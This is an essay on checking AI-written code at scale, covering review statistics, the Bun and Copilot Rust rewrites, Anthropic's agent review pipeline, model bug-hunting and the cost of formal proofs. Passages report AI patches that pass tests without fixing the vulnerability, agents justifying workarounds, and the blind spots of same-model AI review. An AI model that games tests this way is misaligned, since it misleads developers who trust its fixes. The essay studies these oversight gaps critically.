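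Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that agents' work gets either more or less independent review than people's work, depending only on who counts as the author. The developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, and the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a login page, reads the result and approves it. The change has had an independent review if the agent counts as the author, but not if the developer does. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that AIDev doesn't distinguish between agents that act on their own and agents that a person invokes, so the data often can't settle who should count as the author.

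Yu and colleagues found that individual reviewers approve more and comment less over time. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues treat this as conflicting with the trend they found, but both could be true, because a growing share of pull requests can get some review while each review becomes more superficial.

Researchers have to infer effort from the traces it leaves. *On Autopilot?* (2026), for example, uses the number of comments and reviews, automated feedback and the time until a pull request closes. Each of these traces is consistent with careful reading and with none:

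| What the record contains | If somebody read carefully | If nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| An approval without comments | The reviewer read every line and found no fault | The reviewer clicked the button |
| A merge after five minutes | The developer studied the code before opening the pull request | The developer trusted the agent |
| A merge after three days | The reviewer needed the time | The pull request waited in a queue |
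| Twenty comments | A person questioned the design | Automatic tools wrote them |
| No later fix | The code is right | Nobody has run into the bug yet |

Rahman and Shihab found that, after merging, people change agent-written code less often than human-written code, but a larger share of those changes correct mistakes, whereas changes to human code more often adapt it to new needs. This could mean that agents' code is stable except where it is wrong, or that people avoid touching code they don't understand until it breaks.

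Fair comparisons of agent and human code leave little data. *Will It Survive?* (2026) began with all 932,791 pull requests in the AIDev dataset and kept only repositories with both agent and human contributions, a release history, and several other signs of an active project. Limiting the sample to merged changes that added source code left 1,470 agent pull requests and 1,332 human ones. Information about how a change was made and handled only weakly predicted when someone would modify the code.

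### Bun: a million new lines in 11 days

Two rewrites of large programs provide more detail about how people check AI-written code, because the engineers described their methods. The first program is Bun, a popular tool for running and packaging JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had occurred in Bun. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The rewrite took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

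Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needs each piece of memory and tried the method on three files before translating all 1,448 individually. Up to 64 copies of Claude ran at once.

For every change, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers saw only the changed lines, not the author's reasoning. In one case, the new code passed a data channel to a library that would close it a moment later, but Rust would have freed the channel's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time. The code compiled, but a reviewer caught the error.

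The existing tests did much of the checking. They were in TypeScript, so they could run on both the old and new versions. They made more than a million checks on each of the three platforms for which Sumner gives figures. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the rewrite only after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with none deleted or skipped.

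No one could have read the whole change in that time. It added 1,009,272 lines, and a person reading ten lines a minute would need about 1,700 hours, or 42 working weeks. Sumner supervised the process and only spot-checked the code, reading the translation guide, watching the agents' output, comparing "a lot of the code" with the original, and checking that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. When agents began justifying workarounds in long comments, Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

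The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since fixed. One came from two lines that look almost identical, shown here in simplified form:

```
Zig:    assert(insertStale(file) == expected)
        adds the file in every build

Rust:   debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
        adds the file in debug builds only
```

Rust removes the second line, including the step that adds the file, from the version that users get. As a result, a feature that reloads edited files failed in some cases, although it worked in debug builds. Comparing the two versions side by side would make this error harder to notice, because the lines match.

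Another regression was easier to see. The translation used 64 as a placeholder for a much larger number, and a comment beside it labeled it as one. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceed. The AI reviewers missed the error, as did Sumner when he read the code, and more than a million checks failed to detect it.

Even so, 19 known regressions is a small number for a program of this size, and Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the first Rust version fixes. But people had made the decisions that matter most for control before any agent started work. The new program kept the old one's architecture file by file, and existing tests defined much of the correct behavior. In that respect, the rewrite resembles a sketch with very large holes that a model filled in. It provides little evidence about whether people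 could review a million lines of code that had no predecessor.

### GitHub: 128 pull requests in 14.5 weeks

GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust more gradually. Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) describes the result as 800,000 lines of production Rust. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the move took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. An interface between the two languages let old and new parts run together, so GitHub could keep releasing new versions during the move.

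Sumner avoided this approach for Bun because it requires temporary connecting code. But the approach makes oversight easier, because when something breaks, the cause is probably one of the latest changes rather than any of a million new lines.

The pull requests were still far larger than anything in the experiments, averaging more than 6,000 lines of new code each. Someone reading ten lines a minute would need over ten hours to read one of average size, and nearly two arrived every working day. A few full-time reviewers could have kept up, but the published totals don't show how much of the code reviewers read.

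In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Engineer's Codex (2026) lists these two projects alongside recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, and argues that AI has changed the economics of rewriting. Rewrites are also the easiest kind of large program to check after the fact, because a working version already exists.

### Moving the reading to machines

The number of human readers may be the wrong measure, because machines now do much of the reviewing. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that He and colleagues found automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents.

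Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, makes the most developed case for this approach. Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code. The team considers "did a human read the code?" a poor substitute for asking what could go wrong with a change and which check is best placed to catch it. A typical change goes through these steps:

1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the changed lines without having seen the first agent's work.
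2. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on whether each reported bug is real.
3. A separate review looks for security problems. Any unresolved finding from either review blocks the change.
4. A classifier estimates the risk and requires approval from no one, one person or two people. Changes to certain parts of the code always need a person.
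5. Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does, and the team can quickly switch off or undo a faulty change.

The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the person who requested the change. It tracks how often it reverts changes to make sure the time saved on review isn't then spent on repairs. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%.

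That is good evidence that the process kept up with a rapid increase in code. But if merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes would still have risen by 20%. The team can also revert a change only if somebody notices the problem, and it fixes some problems with a new change instead. A change with an undiscovered security hole lowers the revert rate just as a correct change does. Claude may also have improved during those months.

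Fast review can also leave people understanding less of the program. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team says nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in mind. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the reviewing agent spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Wang acknowledges that code review is also meant to spread knowledge through the team. A person who approves changes without that knowledge has little basis for deciding when to reject one.

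Every AI reviewer in this process is a version of Claude, which is also the main author, so the process has the same weakness as OpenAI's use of Codex to review code that Codex wrote. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) gives some evidence of what such a process can miss. In 51 cases from the developer's own logs, a different model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed, and the second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one person's records, and the developer may have sought another opinion mainly on difficult changes. Another review by Claude might also have found some of the bugs. Still, adding an AI reviewer from another company costs much less than adding a human one.

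### Finding bugs that don't cause a crash

Some of the hardest bugs to detect automatically are *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks one of its own rules without crashing. A database with such a bug might return only nine of the ten records that match a search, and the result would look correct to anyone who didn't know there should be ten. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs.

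*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a study of 21 bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite and the rest were in software for images and compression. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired code and asked for inputs that would trigger a bug. An input counted if the faulty and repaired versions gave different results. The model had three runs per bug with each method, and up to 1,000 inputs per run.

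The researchers gave the model only the code in one version of the test, and in the other they also told it the invariant, the rule the code was supposed to follow.

| Method | Found from the code alone | Found when also given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| The model tries to prove the code correct in ordinary language and looks for the point where the argument fails | 8 | 21 |
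| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which uses a solver to find inputs for each path through the program | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

The simplest methods worked best, and models are improving quickly. In code review without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. All 21 bugs were public, so the models' training data may have included information about some of them. But Claude Mythos 5 missed ten without the rules, so it can't have memorized the whole list.

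The difference between the two columns is the result that matters most for sketching. Claude Mythos 5 could recognize almost every violation once it knew the rule, so in the other test it mainly lacked a statement of what the program should do. Fixed contracts require people to write such statements. Writing down a project's invariants can therefore also improve ordinary AI review, even if nobody ever proves that the code satisfies them.

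The second column makes the task look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers already knew the bug and supplied the rule it broke, which narrowed the model's search. A developer reviewing new code would have to write hundreds of rules without knowing which mattered. The grader also had the repaired version for comparison, whereas a real reviewer has to decide whether a surprising result is wrong.

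*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows why some errors can't be found by reading the code, however capable the reader is. In one of its experiments, the planted bugs broke conventions from outside programming. Aircraft maintenance, for example, comes due when either the flying hours or the number of flights reaches a limit:

```
correct:   due if   hours >= limit1   or    flights >= limit2
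planted:   due if   hours >= limit1   and   flights >= limit2
```

Both lines are sensible code, and only someone who knows the maintenance rule can tell which is right. Another bug applied a flat tax rate where the law uses brackets, which a reviewer might suspect from the arithmetic alone. When four models from three developers reviewed code with planted bugs, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how far the rule could be inferred from the code. Each experiment had only five functions, so the exact percentages mean little, but the aircraft example doesn't depend on the sample size. Using a different model wouldn't help if it also lacked the rule. A formal contract would catch the error only if its author knew the rule and wrote it down correctly.

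### Confirming and fixing what the machines find

Bug-finding agents have also found many bugs outside controlled tests. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's logic-bug benchmark turned up 316 bugs besides the 21 researchers were looking for. Developers already knew of 189 of these, which left 127 to report. In separate searches, Claude found flaws in macOS and more than 100 bugs in the part of the Linux kernel that checks small programs before running them.

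It also found a five-line Rust program that reads freed memory, which Rust is supposed to prevent in code of that kind. The cause had been in the compiler for more than seven years. Sumner moved Bun to Rust mainly for protection against such errors, and many proofs also assume that a compiler is correct. Machine review and proof can therefore support each other, with agents searching for errors in the tools that proofs depend on.

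Human experts still had to confirm the finding. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust specialist, so he asked people who knew the language to check the example before he reported it. The researchers are holding other suspected bugs for the same check, so that the compiler's developers don't get many poor reports.

CyberScoop reports that Claude Mythos flagged 23,019 potential vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Experts reviewed 1,752 of the ones it rated high or critical and confirmed over 90% as real. False alarms are a smaller obstacle than people's limited capacity to sort, report and repair the bugs, which Anthropic called the limiting factor. The 90% figure doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the model missed, which someone deciding whether to trust a program would most want to know.

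If AI also writes the repairs, people have more code to review. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities in real software (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Both models had low success rates. Some repairs covered only part of the vulnerable code, and others added a fragile check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The sample was small and chosen for its difficulty, and the models are no longer the newest. But a repair that passes its tests and leaves the flaw in place is particularly risky, because people will probably stop looking for the flaw.

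Some developers have stopped reading the code of certain programs. Stannard's *Software 2.0* describes a tool that splits operating-system commands into their parts so that an AI assistant can recognize commands its user has already approved. A mistake in the tool could let the assistant run a command the user never approved. Even so, Stannard rarely reads the tool's code, which agents have written while working unattended for days at a time.

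Stannard names three conditions that make this possible. The tool has a narrow task, and it rejects any command that is too complex to analyze. Stannard can test it on thousands of example commands with known answers in under a minute. Stannard also runs the assistant that uses the tool, so errors show up quickly and become new tests. Most of Stannard's effort goes into the specifications and examples. Stannard thinks the vast majority of software doesn't meet these conditions, particularly applications that handle users' data and connect to other systems. Stannard also thinks people should still read most AI-written code.

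## How proof, specification and upkeep grow with program size

The time needed to read a program grows roughly in proportion to its length. The work of proving it correct can grow much faster, because each part may affect facts that many other parts rely on. Machines now do most of that work, but people still have to decide what the program should do, and decide again when their needs change.

### Proof length before and after AI

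The usual reference point is seL4, the operating-system kernel whose proof took about 20 person-years. Kleppmann counts 23 lines of proof for every line of code, but that includes proofs that a program generated. Counting only handwritten proof gives 19, according to *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), which compares seL4 with other verified systems software:

| System | Code (lines) | Specification (lines) | Proof (lines) | Proof per line of code | Specification per line of code |
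|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 19 | 0.58 |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | 15 | 0.22 |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | 6 | 0.45 |
| Ironclad | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 | 5 | 0.50 |

Klein (2014) reports that about nine of the 20 person-years went into general tools and libraries, which leaves 11 for seL4 itself. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The other landmark is CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that compiled programs behave like their source code. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) reports that the part that produces assembly code took 37,000 lines of Rocq. The compiler itself made up 14% of those lines, so each line of program needed about six lines of verification.

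A low ratio of proof to code may reflect a weak specification rather than an efficient method. The same sorting function has a short proof if its specification requires only that the result be in order, and a longer one if the result must also contain the original numbers.

The size of the specification is a better guide. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* describes a study of 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and a public archive, in which proof length grew with the square of the size of the statement. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that seL4's specification grew in proportion to its code, and effort in proportion to proof length. Together these findings suggest that doubling the size of a program quadruples the effort of proving it. However, a later study found a good fit to the quadratic pattern in only about 50 of 200 proof collections,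 with software proofs prominent among the best fits.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* turns this into a formula, using seL4's 10,000 lines and 20 person-years as the reference:

```
effort for n lines  =  20 person-years × (n / 10,000)²
```

It predicts about nine person-years for a kernel the size of xv6, a teaching system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6 with Claude Code in 102 days, as they describe in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. If both worked full time, that is a little over half a person-year, or about one-sixteenth of the prediction. This ratio is rough because the two kernels and their theorems differ. Philipp estimates that agents cut the cost of assurance for the SPARK security software by a factor of 20 to 40.

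Even with a sixteenfold speed-up, the formula gives 8,000 person-years for an 800,000-line program proved in one piece. Dividing the program into k independent modules would reduce the total by a factor of k:

```
one piece:    S²
k modules:    k × (S/k)²  =  S²/k
```

Dividing the program into 100 modules reduces the estimate from 8,000 person-years to 80. This understates the work, because modules also need specifications where they meet and a proof that they work together. The calculation also fails when every part of a program depends on every other part, as in seL4, where 80% of the effort in the larger of two proof steps went into invariants. But it suggests that a person who divides a program well can save more work than a faster prover would.

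### When a long proof is a problem

The agents wrote 1,266,274 lines of Rocq for xv6, or about 190 per line of kernel code, ten times seL4's ratio. The total is high partly because the agents often chose to spell out steps that a human would leave to Rocq's automatic search, since explicit steps check faster. An agent later ported the work to Lean in about half as many lines. Agents can also write shorter proofs than people. For the cryptographic library that CryptoProver verified, Sun and colleagues count 27,993 lines of proof by the agent and 33,502 by people.

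Nobody has to read these lines, so their number hardly affects the human workload. Kaashoek and Zeldovich themselves worked on the overall plan, the abstractions and the intermediate specifications. They typed 6,058 prompts totaling 160,000 words, or about 24 words for every line of the kernel. Most prompts were short instructions to prove the next function. In the long ones, they chose or rejected an abstraction.

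Length still affects computing costs, because an agent may reread its work at every step. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) compared four agent designs on one small proof, using the same model and prices. Three succeeded, costing $2.36, $8.67 and $10.74. Their proofs were similar in size, and most of the extra cost of the two expensive agents came from resending a growing record of the session. The whole xv6 proof cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers.

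Checking proofs also takes time. A full build of the xv6 proof takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, including 17 minutes to list the axioms behind the main theorem. At the same rate, checking the 180 million lines about open-source libraries would take more than six days. The Lean version of the xv6 proof checks about five times faster, but the wait after a small edit is still long.

### How many specifications a large program needs

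Vero's repositories allow a rough estimate of how much people would have to specify. They have 2,705 specifications for about 125,000 lines of source code. GitHub's rewritten Copilot runtime has about 800,000 lines, so at the same density:

```
125,000 lines / 2,705 specifications   =   46 lines per specification
800,000 lines / 46                     =   about 17,000 specifications
```

In the experiment with Python programmers, people who spotted a wrong postcondition took about two minutes. At that rate, checking 17,000 specifications would take about 570 hours, or 14 working weeks, compared with 33 weeks to read the code at ten lines a minute. But people in the experiment missed half of the incorrect postconditions, and checking specifications one at a time wouldn't reveal conflicts between them.

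The estimate assumes that a large application needs as many specifications per line as Vero's mostly small libraries. Klein and colleagues found proportional growth in seL4, which gives some support for a constant density of specification within one program. But the density varies between programs. In the table above, seL4 has more than twice as much specification per line as CertiKOS.

The true number could be far lower, because one contract can cover a whole module and much of an application may only pass data along. Proving only that nothing crashes takes very few statements, as the 239 proofs about 123 libraries show.

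People may also not need to read most function specifications. For xv6, the agents wrote 85,030 lines of them, almost 13 per line of code. The meaning of the main theorem depends on just 4,627 lines of definitions, plus an existing 21,000-line model of the RISC-V processor. An error in a function specification can't make the main theorem false, because Rocq has checked the whole proof. The main theorem is compact partly because it covers little of what users can do. It specifies what appears on the console for a handful of commands, including `echo`, `cat` and `grep`.

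The number could also be far higher. Vero covers selected parts of its source projects, so the density would be higher if the 125,000 lines include code outside those parts. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) compares proof tasks from real systems with small algorithmic ones. The system files were 30 times as long and had 50 times as much specification. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) reports an average of 498 lines of specification per system task, and 2,037 for a group of controllers whose tasks often require a model of the entire system. Seventeen thousand specifications of that length would together be longer than the program.

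Definitions also add to what people have to read. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an agent turned an old research paper about concurrent programs into 2,535 lines of Lean. More than half were definitions, and the engineer directing the agent thought auditing them carefully would be arduous.

### What a change costs

A proof can fail after a change that has no effect on what the program does. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, made 458 such changes to short Lean programs and tried the old proofs again. One change moved a function's body into a helper, as in this simplified example:

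```
before:   lastDigit(n) = n mod 10

after:    helper(n)    = n mod 10
          lastDigit(n) = helper(n)
```

In the supplied proof, Lean replaces `lastDigit` with its definition and simplifies. After the change, that definition is only a call to `helper`, so the simplifier makes no progress and the proof fails. Only 4% of the supplied human proofs still worked after structural changes like this, compared with 13% to 27% of proofs from three specialized models. However, changing a single name fixed most of the failures eligible for that repair (51 of 54 human proofs and 58 of 85 model proofs).

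It's harder to change a component's contract. Suppose people change `root`'s contract so that it rounds to the nearest whole number instead of down. `isSquare` still gives correct answers, but its proof used the old contract, so an agent has to write a new proof. Another function might use `root` to find the largest square grid that n tiles can fill. For eight tiles it would now return a three-by-three grid, which needs nine. Its proof would fail because the function is now wrong, and a person may have to decide whether to change the grid function or restore the old contract.

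seL4's history shows how much these dependencies can cost when people do the repairs. Klein gives these examples, in working time for one person:

| Change | Work to build it | Work to restore the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | About a day | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines existing calls | A day | Less than a quarter of a month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several months | 1.5–2 years |
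| Single-use reply permissions | Changed less than 5% of the code | About a year |

The last change let the kernel create a permission during a call and delete it after one use. Creating and deleting permissions is safe only under many conditions, which now had to hold along many new code paths. Some did not hold, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. This work took 17% of the original proof effort.

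Agents greatly reduce the work of routine upkeep. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof for 26 new versions of the xv6 source. The proof covers the exact compiled program, so even a small edit affects it by moving addresses throughout the program. The median update took an agent 35 minutes and two human prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, because a new check in the code had changed its specification and most of the kernel's addresses had moved. Updating the processor model and revising the page-table proofs took 10.9 hours. None of these examples clearly matches the reply permissions in scope, so it is still unknown how much work such a change would take with agents. In Galois's experiment, the agent often got stuck when it had to redefine a basic type that much of the work used.

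Repeated repairs can also change a specification without anyone deciding to change it. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) calls this "theory drift" and traces one project's history through 23 stable proof states and 36 broken ones. Each edit may look acceptable on its own, but together the edits can result in a proof of a different claim from the original. *CAPRI* (2026) checks each AI repair separately for a valid proof and for edits outside the permitted region. This protects a frozen contract from accidental changes, but when requirements change, a person has to approve the new contract.

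### Parts that resist specification

*Static coverage in deductive software verification* presents a way to measure how much verified code a specification constrains. A piece of code counts as uncovered if the proof would still pass no matter what code replaced it. The measure can expose gaps within verified code, but some parts of ordinary software rarely get a usable specification.

The xv6 theorem specifies a text interface exactly, including the prompt and the permitted error messages. But it only restricts which output is allowed, so a system that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore suggest running xv6 to check that it responds. For a graphical interface, *OSFoundry* (2026) had agents extend an operating system by changing a written specification. The agents compiled and ran the code and reviewed it against the specification, but didn't prove anything about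 it.

Outside services and devices may not behave as their specification assumes. The xv6 proof relies on models of a disk and other hardware, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich used 77 tests to compare the models with two processor designs and an emulator. They found 35 discrepancies. In one, the disk model handled requests in order, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. The researchers corrected the model and updated the proof.

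*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) applied a similar idea to a distributed system by checking whether its specification allowed recorded runs of the real program. These checks found bugs in the program that checking the specification alone could not. A team could record the responses of an outside payment service in the same way, but the provider might change the service's behavior the next day.

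Concurrency is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. The xv6 proof covers eight processor cores running at once, while the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*. But the xv6 proof doesn't show that every process keeps making progress, or that one process can't leak data to another. *S-Bus* (2026), a system that coordinates AI agents, has proofs about its algorithm but not a full proof of its Rust code, which runs asynchronously. Verus's support for asynchronous Rust is still under development.

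The model behind the seL4 proof doesn't include time, so timing needs separate methods. One analysis gave an upper bound of 436 microseconds for a system call, while the longest call Klein's team observed took 81. The true maximum lies between the two, and a safety engineer has to assume the higher number.

*CrossCheck I* (2026) presents a logic for proving limits on the resources a program uses, with proofs in Lean. Developers can also measure speed while they work on the proof. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) gives agents benchmark results as they write distributed databases and prove them correct. But even when a specification exists, developers can optimize code faster than they can verify it. In seL4, the verified fast route for messages took 227 processor cycles, while the best unverified version took 188.

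### A verified core inside ordinary software

These limits favor a compromise in which people freeze and verify a small core, then review the rest as usual. The core has to limit the damage the other code can do. In Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, the verified seL4 kernel separates critical functions from Linux virtual machines that run older and proprietary software. A team of testers with full control of one virtual machine couldn't break out of it or interfere with the rest of the system, though the same team had successfully attacked baseline versions of the research program's test vehicles.

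Only a tiny part of such a system is verified. Trustworthy Systems reports a proof covering 7,500 of seL4's 8,700 lines of C, but not the start-up code or the assembly. Even if the software in the Linux machines came to only one million lines, the proved kernel code would be less than 1% of the total. The kernel can contain a bad program but can't make it correct, so a faulty navigation display in one of the Linux machines could still show the wrong position.

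Faults then tend to appear at the boundary. The prover can find a mismatch there when both sides are under proof, but not when only one is. In xv6, kernel messages and user programs wrote to the same serial port under different locking rules. Each part had passed its own proof, but the combined proof failed because both parts were treated as controlling the port.

In 2009 CompCert's back end had about 5,200 lines of verified program and 1,000 lines written directly in another language, so roughly five-sixths of it was verified. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that none of the problems found over the years were in the verified parts. Most of the back end's bugs were in its last step, which expands and prints the assembly instructions.

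Ordinary code that calls the verified core can also break the assumptions behind its proofs. A proof of `root` assumes that n isn't negative, but an unverified caller can still pass a negative number. Either the core has to check such conditions while it runs, or people have to check every caller. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities in the library, but it found missing "unsafe" labels and incorrect comments about safety, which programmers rely on when they call the code.

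Philipp found a similar fault in a solver-checking project. An AI-written checker had passed verification, but the code at the output boundary of its verified core could print the wrong verdict. The agent's own checks had all passed, and only independent review and testing revealed the error.
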